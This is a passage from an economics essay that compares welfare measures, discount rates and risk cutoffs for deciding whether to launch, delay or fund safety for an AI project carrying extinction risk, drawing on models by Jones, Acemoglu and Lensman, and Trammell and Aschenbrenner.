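The γg term cancels because the dollars used to measure the future life lose value at the same rate. The remaining g/v term reflects that life is slightly better when people are richer, and it shrinks as v rises. A planner should therefore discount lives at roughly ρ, or a little less.

The error is very large when growth is fast. At 10 percent growth, discounting $250,000 at 21 percent for 50 years leaves $7, while the correct value is about $177,000. An agency that combined today's price of life with the right discount rate for dollars would conclude that almost no spending to prevent an AI disaster in 2076 was justified.

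The correction also matters over short periods. Discounting the benefit of Shulman and Thornley's safety package for ten years at the official 7 percent a year, with a fixed value per life, roughly halved it to $646 billion. At 1 percent, the benefit would be $1.15 trillion, almost three times the expected cost.

The rate for lives is still 0.7 percent if the value of life rises only in proportion to income, as studies of what people pay for safety suggest. In the first example, the value of life then grows by 2 percent a year. With v = 6, this implies a γ of about 0.83, which lowers r from 5 percent to 2.7 percent, and subtracting the 2 percent growth leaves 0.7 percent. Subtracting it from the original 5 percent would give 3 percent, but that calculation mixes two values of γ.

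British officials applied this reasoning in the 2022 edition of the Green Book, which discounted health and life at 1.5 percent by leaving out the part of the usual rate that reflects rising consumption.

### Why higher curvature has opposite effects

In standard climate models, a higher γ usually weakens the case for acting now. With ρ = 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, raising γ from 1 to 2 raises r from 3 to 5 percent. The present value of $1 million of damage a century away then falls from $50,000 to $6,700. In the running AI example, raising γ from 1 to 2 instead makes the planner more cautious, lowering the risk cutoff from 28 to 13 percent.

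Both results follow from the idea that extra consumption does little for people who are already rich. Cutting emissions reduces consumption today and mostly gives extra consumption to richer people later, so a high γ counts against it. The AI project also offers extra consumption to people who would be well off without it, but it puts everyone's life at risk, and with a high γ the extra consumption does not justify that risk.

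The climate result depends on future people actually being richer. Suppose they will consume four times as much as people do today, except for a 5 percent chance that a climate disaster leaves them with a fifth of today's consumption. An extra dollar for them would then have the following value relative to a dollar now, before any pure time preference:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
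| Consumption certain to rise fourfold | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| With a 5% chance of disaster | 0.49 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

When disaster is possible, a higher γ strengthens the case for climate policy, because the poor outcome carries most of the weight in the average. Weitzman's dismal theorem covers the limiting case, in which that weight becomes infinite.

The AI result can also change if consumption would permanently fall by half without the project. The cutoffs for the tenfold gain would then be 36 percent at γ = 1, 28 percent at γ = 2 and 31 percent at γ = 3. A higher γ would no longer clearly favor caution, because the project would save people from poverty as well as make them rich. Few economists expect a decline that large, though Growiec and Prettner mention that aging populations, diminishing returns to research and the cost of cutting carbon emissions could slow growth without AI.

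### When patience changes the answer

In the running example, ρ has no effect on the cutoff, because it changes welfare with and without the project by the same factor. Patience starts to matter once the world without AI also grows. For an AI that delivers infinite consumption at once, the cutoff in Jones's second model is

p* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/d)

where d is the effective discount rate, which combines time preference, mortality and births. With v = 6 and growth of 2 percent without AI, this gives

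| Effective discount rate | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 10.2% | 4.3% |
| 2% | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 79% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At γ = 2, ordinary growth brings people close to the upper limit of utility within a couple of centuries. An impatient planner cares mostly about the decades before that, when AI would make a visible difference. As the discount rate approaches zero, the planner gives more weight to the later centuries, when people would be nearly as well off without AI as long as they were alive, and the cutoff also approaches zero.

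This effect is weaker if the economy would grow more slowly without AI. With γ = 2 and a discount rate of 0.5 percent, lowering g₀ from 2 to 1 percent raises the cutoff from 2.9 to 4.8 percent. If the economy would not grow without AI, the discount rate again has no effect on the cutoff, which is 14 percent. If AI also lengthened lives, greater patience could make the planner accept more risk.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. In their tables, this is true at γ = 1, but at γ = 2 a more patient population accepts a lower risk whenever AI brings growth of at least 10 percent. The table below gives their results for 30 percent growth, along with cutoffs recalculated with v = 6 because their planner's zero point appears to be one dollar a year.

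| ρ | γ = 1, paper | γ = 1, v = 6 | γ = 2, paper | γ = 2, v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 47% | 0.0013% | 8.7% |
| 3% | 45% | 59% | 0.0012% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 69% | 78% | 0.0007% | 4.8% |
| 0.2% | 88% | 91% | 0.0002% | 1.4% |

The zero point affects the size of the cutoffs but not whether greater patience raises or lowers them. At γ = 1, 30 percent growth adds 0.30 to each person's utility every year, compared with 0.0175 without AI. The utility gap between the two futures widens forever, and a more patient planner gives more weight to the later years, when the gap is larger. At γ = 2, utility in both futures approaches the same ceiling of 7, and even the slow-growing economy is only 0.03 below it after 200 years.

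When γ is below 1, a low discount rate can make total welfare infinite. At γ = 0.7 and 30 percent growth, this happens unless ρ is above 9 percent. A planner with a ρ of 1, 3 or 5 percent would therefore accept any risk short of certain extinction. At a ρ of 0.2 percent, welfare without AI is also infinite, so the planner can't compare welfare with and without AI.

The discount rate also matters when waiting makes AI safer. A planner who counts only consumption would reject the ten-year delay that most Australians in Noetel's survey favored at any discount rate above about half a percent. With γ = 2 and v = 6, the tenfold gain is worth much less than the lives at stake, and the delay is worthwhile at any rate below 4.4 percent, so a planner could agree with those respondents without being unusually patient.

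Discounting has its largest effect when the danger comes long after the benefits. Suppose AI brings 30 percent growth but is certain to cause extinction at a known date. With γ = 1.5 and v = 6, the planner would accept AI if extinction were more than 38 years away at a ρ of 5 percent, 63 years at 3 percent, 214 years at 1 percent and about 1,570 years at 0.2 percent. With no discounting, the planner would refuse AI whatever the date, because humanity's future without AI would have infinite value in this model.

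### Extinction risk as a discount rate

If extinction has a constant hazard rate of M a year, humanity survives to time t with probability e^(−Mt). Expected utility at that time then has a weight of

e^(−(ρ + M)t)

so the hazard works exactly like extra time preference, and the Ramsey formula becomes r = ρ + M + γg. Stern's 0.1 percent is a hazard of this kind. Over a century it amounts to a 9.5 percent chance of extinction. The 2022 Green Book attributed 1 of the 1.5 points in Britain's ρ to catastrophic risk. That would be a 63 percent chance of extinction per century, but it also covered lesser events that could wipe out a project's benefits.

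A planner who takes ρ from either source and then adds a survival term, S(t), counts some of the risk twice.

A planner should treat a one-off risk as a single cut to the weight of every later year, not as part of the discount rate. If launching an AI carries a 5 percent chance of immediate extinction, every later year loses 5 percent of its weight. Spreading the same risk over a century gives a hazard of about 0.05 percent a year, and if the planner applies that hazard forever, a year 1,000 years from now loses about 40 percent of its weight.

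The selfish person in *The Paradox of Doom* is therefore more impatient than the dynasty. Suppose each person faces a 1 percent yearly chance of dying and humanity faces a 0.5 percent yearly chance of extinction. The selfish person discounts the future at about 1.5 percent a year, the sum of the two risks, while a dynasty of constant size discounts it at only 0.5 percent. If people cared only about passing on their genes, a child would replace about half of the genes lost in a death, and the rate would be around 1 percent. Extinction risk counts in full in all three cases because no one can protect against it by having children.

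Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the risk of extinction may be counterproductive. People who come to believe extinction is more likely will discount the future more and invest less in preventing extinction, which makes it more likely still. Growiec and Prettner offer this as one reason societies spend so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and AI disasters.

However, their model treats the hazard as fixed and includes no spending on prevention. They infer the effect on prevention from the higher discount rate. They allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk, but that covers any measure worth funding as protection against extinction.

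If utility stays constant over time, total welfare is u/(ρ + M), and spending that lowers M raises welfare. The table shows the share of consumption people would permanently give up for a lower hazard, with ρ = 1 percent, γ = 2 and v = 6. The last column shows the present value of an ordinary investment that pays a dollar in 50 years if humanity survives.

| Yearly hazard | To lower it by 0.1 points | To halve it | Value of $1 in 50 years |
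|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 21% | 58 cents |
| 1% | 23% | 60% | 37 cents |
| 5% | 9% | 71% | 5 cents |

A higher risk of catastrophe clearly lowers the value of ordinary investments, such as railways. It also lowers the value of a measure that removes a fixed 0.1 percentage points of risk, because the people the measure saves are more likely to die from the remaining risk. But it raises the value of a measure that halves the risk. People would give up 21 percent of their consumption to halve a risk of 0.1 percent, and 60 percent to halve a risk of 1 percent.

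It therefore matters whether safety work removes a fixed amount of risk or a fixed share of it. Jones's model of safety spending assumes that it removes a share, so a greater danger justifies more spending. That assumption is plausible for a technique that makes AI systems reliably follow instructions, since it could prevent most of the harm whether the initial risk was 1 or 20 percent. A measure against one rare kind of accident would remove something closer to a fixed amount.

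The argument works better when the danger people learn about is different from the one they could prevent. Suppose nuclear war and pandemics carry a combined extinction hazard of 1 percent a year, and a safety program would prevent an AI catastrophe 50 years from now. Humanity has only a 61 percent chance of surviving the other dangers until then, so the program is worth 39 percent less than it would be without them.

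## How far the choice of measure changes AI policy

A government that faces a dangerous AI project can allow it, forbid it, delay it, or pay to make it safer. The welfare measure affects each of these decisions differently. The table lists the risk cutoffs for the project that multiplies consumption by ten, with v set at 6 wherever γ appears.

| Welfare measure | Risk cutoff | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
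| Total consumption or GDP | 90% | Every dollar counts the same, and a death costs only lost consumption |
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 28% | Each doubling of consumption adds the same utility |
| γ = 2 | 13% | Utility can rise by at most a sixth |
| γ = 3 | 7.6% | Utility can rise by at most a twelfth |
| γ = 2, remaining years doubled | 57% | The ceiling on a year's utility doesn't limit the number of years |
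| Life satisfaction | 20% | Ten times the income lifts people from 7 to 8.7 out of 10 |
| γ = 2, with 2% growth anyway | 6.5% | People would get richer without AI |
| γ = 2, one fifth of people get all the gains | 3.2% | Everyone bears the risk, but few benefit |

### Allowing or forbidding the project

The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 percent. At that level, the project passes in every row except the last.

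A planner who maximizes expected welfare should use the mean risk estimate rather than the median. Suppose nine experts put the risk of extinction at 1 percent, one puts it at 91 percent, and each is equally likely to be right. The median is 1 percent, but the overall chance of extinction is 10 percent, which is the mean. In the 2023 survey, the mean was 16.2 percent. At that risk the project still passes under total consumption, log utility, life satisfaction and doubled lifespans, and fails in the other four rows. The mean treats every respondent as equally credible, including those who gave extreme answers. The survey question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

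*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, separates fast and slow AI progress. In May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 2 percent if AI remains an assistant to human workers, and 10 percent if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. A planner choosing between these two worlds should focus on the difference of about 8 percentage points, since forbidding the faster path would not remove the other 2. If that whole difference were extinction risk, the project would pass at γ = 2 and narrowly fail at γ = 3. The extinction risk must be lower, because most people could survive such a catastrophe.

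Forecasters with good track records have given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The project passes in every row at either figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall. This gives a planner little reason to prefer one group's forecast through 2100 over the other's.

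The answers also depend on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 percent to a close variant of the 2023 question. Prominent individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eight of them, ranging from 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Sources can differ even on one person's estimate, as Growiec and Prettner's collection lists Hinton at 50 percent. At γ = 2, six of the eight would have to reject the project, and the ranges given for Hinton and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, include the cutoff. Under total consumption, only Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky would clearly have to reject it.

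*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

### When a pause pays

Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk from p to p′. Launching now is worth (1 − p)W₁. If the planner waits, people first live for another year as they do today. That year is worth rW₀, where r is the discount rate on utility, because a constant stream of utility with a total value of W₀ provides rW₀ each year. The project then goes ahead at the lower risk, a year later, so waiting is worth

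rW₀ + (1 − r)(1 − p′)W₁

Dividing both values by W₁ and replacing W₀/W₁ with 1 − p* shows that waiting is better if

p − p′ > r(p* − p′)

The left side is the reduction in risk, and the right side is the loss from getting the benefits a year late. This loss is larger for more valuable projects, which also have a higher cutoff. The table uses a discount rate of 2 percent.

| | Cut in risk needed if almost none remains | Share of a 5% risk that the year must remove |
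|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 1.8 points | 35% |
| γ = 1 | 0.55 points | 9% |
| γ = 2 | 0.26 points | 3.3% |
| γ = 3 | 0.15 points | 1.1% |

A planner who counts only consumption would therefore delay a project with a 5 percent risk only if a year of safety work removed at least a third of that risk. At γ = 2, removing a thirtieth would be enough. If the remaining risk is above the cutoff, the right side is negative and the planner should wait even if the work doesn't reduce the risk, because launching would still be a mistake.

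If AI would lengthen lives, a delay has to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile, as in Bostrom's timing model. Someone with 40 years left uses up 2.5 percent of them by waiting a year. If the project would double those years, the cutoff is 57 percent and the delay has to cut the risk by 1.4 percentage points. The required cut also rises if AI would end other threats to survival. If those threats carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, the cut needed at γ = 2 rises from 0.26 to 0.36 points.

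The reduction in risk from a year of delay is far less certain than any of these thresholds. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1 percent and, so that a rival cannot catch up, to delay development by at most a year. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all the computing power goes to safety, for a total of about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, or at most 30 months with the delay. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as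 Gan assumes.

In one version of this plan, the developer works only on safety at first and then follows its original development schedule. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's wait it can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent even when safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work.

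A cut of 67 points would justify the delay under every measure in the table. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A pause would not reduce the risk if the developer stopped all research and only served customers, because safety knowledge would not grow and the existing model would remain dangerous. Under the pause rule, such a pause is a mistake whenever the project is worth launching.

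### Safety spending depends on what money can do

The table shows how the best yearly safety budget in Jones's model, as a share of GDP, changes with curvature and effectiveness. The last column includes all ten years of sacrifice, whereas the published model includes only one, and it also raises the risk to 5 percent.

| What varies | Published model, 1% risk | All ten years counted, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
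| γ of 1, 2 or 3 | 18%, 16%, 14% | 9%, 8%, 7% |
| Spending can remove 20%, 50% or 80% of the risk | 6%, 16%, 21% | 0%, 8%, 13% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20%, 50% or 80% of that removable part | 7%, 16%, 12% | 0%, 8%, 9% |

The curvature γ matters little here because Jones takes the value of a life directly from the VSL, regardless of γ. A higher γ only increases the welfare lost with each further sacrifice. How effectively spending reduces the risk can determine whether society should spend anything at all. If spending is very effective, the best budget can also be smaller, as the last row shows for the published model, because less money is needed to remove most of the risk.

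The choice of measure still matters because measures differ in how they value life. Under the value of a statistical life (VSL), death counts as the loss of 180 years of consumption, and a planner would start spending to reduce the risk once it reached 2.4 percent. If death counted as the loss of 40 years instead, the planner would spend nothing until the risk reached about 11 percent.

### Adopting AI gradually

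The cutoff and the pause rule both treat a launch as a single event. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch to AI at a different time. AI improves faster than the old technology, but it may turn out to have harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If it does, some sectors that have already switched cannot go back.

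The planner in this model maximizes discounted output minus damage, so every dollar counts equally. Such a planner would accept a 90 percent risk in the running example but is cautious here because the damage can be several times a sector's output and may be permanent.

Waiting helps because people learn from each year that passes without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that AI is harmful in this way. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of that chance falls to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent. The planner allows AI first in the sectors where it could do the least damage and adds others as the estimate falls.

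Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows along with AI's abilities. At the model's discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of a permanent loss is 71 times the first year's loss if the loss grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little of their value. But if the damage would be smaller than the output AI adds, faster growth speeds up adoption.

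These dates depend on the generous assumptions that people learn equally fast no matter how few sectors use AI, and that the chance that AI is harmful does not rise as it improves. In reality, ten safe years with chatbots would provide little evidence about a system that can outthink everyone. The model also cannot handle growth faster than its discount rate, because total welfare would then be infinite. That excludes the 10 percent growth in Jones's model and the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario.

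### When faster growth lowers the risk

Delay can also be dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, the risk of living with existing technology, from transition risk, the risk of developing new technology.

State risk builds up over time. If a stage of technology carries a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction and lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 5 percent. Passing through that stage twice as fast halves the total risk. If technology stops advancing, people face the same yearly danger forever, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Humanity has a chance of lasting only if the yearly risk falls toward zero fast enough that the sum of the risks over all future years stays finite.

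Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the yearly existential risk can first rise with technology and then fall as people get richer, because a planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar theory about pollution.

In their model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1. At γ = 1 (log utility), the planner keeps spending so much on consumption that the yearly risk falls too slowly, and extinction is eventually certain. Log utility therefore makes the planner both more willing to gamble on AI and less willing to pay for lasting safety.

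The benefit of speed in their example is small. They set γ at 1.5, growth at 2 percent, and today's risk at 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises this chance by 0.7 percentage points, so a jump that itself carried a risk above about 1.1 percent would make survival less likely. Even if an AI ended all other dangers at once, improving the chance of survival could justify at most a 35 percent risk from the AI itself.

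The effect of speed on transition risk depends on whether experiments are more dangerous when done at the same time. If each new AI system carries a fixed risk, faster development only brings the same total risk forward. If doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly danger, faster development raises the total. That seems likely when safety researchers need time to study one system before the next arrives. The experts in the 2026 survey also thought faster progress would be more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. However, their forecasts stop in 2100, so slow progress may only delay some of the risk it appears to avoid.

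Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion also requires good policy. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of technology. Speeding up technology then exposes people to greater dangers before the protection is ready, and can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. The December 2025 revision, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one against slowing the most dangerous AI projects while medicine and safety research continue.

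### Is the probability more important than the measure?

Estimates of extinction risk range from almost zero to near certainty. The table changes one input at a time to test whether the choice of measure also matters much. The baseline is a 5 percent risk, a tenfold rise in consumption, γ = 2 and v = 6, which together make the project worth 9 percent of present welfare.

| What varies | Range | Change in expected welfare |
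|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 1% to 25% | +14% to −14% |
| Curvature | γ = 1 to γ = 3 | +31% to +3% |
| Rise in consumption | Twofold to a hundredfold | +3% to +11% |
| Remaining years of life | Unchanged to doubled | +9% to +119% |
| Who gains | Everyone to one fifth of people | +9% to −2% |

If the economy would not grow without AI, the probability of catastrophe can turn the project from a good decision into a bad one, but γ and the size of the consumption gain cannot. Changing γ from 1 to 3 alters the project's value as much as changing the risk from 1 to 25 percent, but it does not change whether to accept a 5 percent risk. But if the economy would grow 2 percent without AI, the highest acceptable risk is 6.5 percent at γ = 2 and 2.5 percent at γ = 3, so a 5 percent risk is acceptable at γ = 2 but not at γ = 3.

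The probability of catastrophe matters much less if the planner counts only consumption. The project then raises expected welfare by 890 percent at a 1 percent risk and by 650 percent at a 25 percent risk, so better forecasts within that range would not change the decision. Doubling lifespans has a similar effect at γ = 2, keeping the project worthwhile at any risk up to 57 percent. A planner therefore has to decide how to value lives, and whether AI would extend them, before knowing how useful a better estimate of the risk would be.

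### When nobody decides for everyone

Companies and governments do not bear all the risks they create. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a company counts only the harm it would suffer itself, so it adopts AI too early. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could damage democracy while making money for social media platforms.

A government could tax each use of AI according to its expected harm to others, but it would need to know how that harm differs between sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest banning AI from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

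No government can impose its AI rules on a rival state. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early version of Aschenbrenner's work, objects that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Wealth would then not bring the safety that the Kuznets curve predicts.

Even without that fear, two cautious countries can end up taking a risk that neither wants. Suppose each can build an AI that makes its own people ten times richer but adds a separate 10 percent chance of killing everyone in both countries. With γ = 2 and v = 6, expected utility for people in one country is

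| | The other country holds back | The other country launches |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 6.00 | 5.40 |
| This country launches | 6.21 | 5.59 |

Each country does better by launching, whatever the other does. But if both launch, the total risk is 19 percent and people in both countries are worse off than if neither had launched, so a planner acting for both would decide against launching.

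The problem remains under a more cautious measure. It arises when each country's AI carries a risk between 6.7 and 13 percent at γ = 2, and between 3.9 and 7.6 percent at γ = 3. Within those ranges, both countries would gain from an agreement to hold back, but each would also gain by breaking it, so they would need a way to verify compliance and punish violations.
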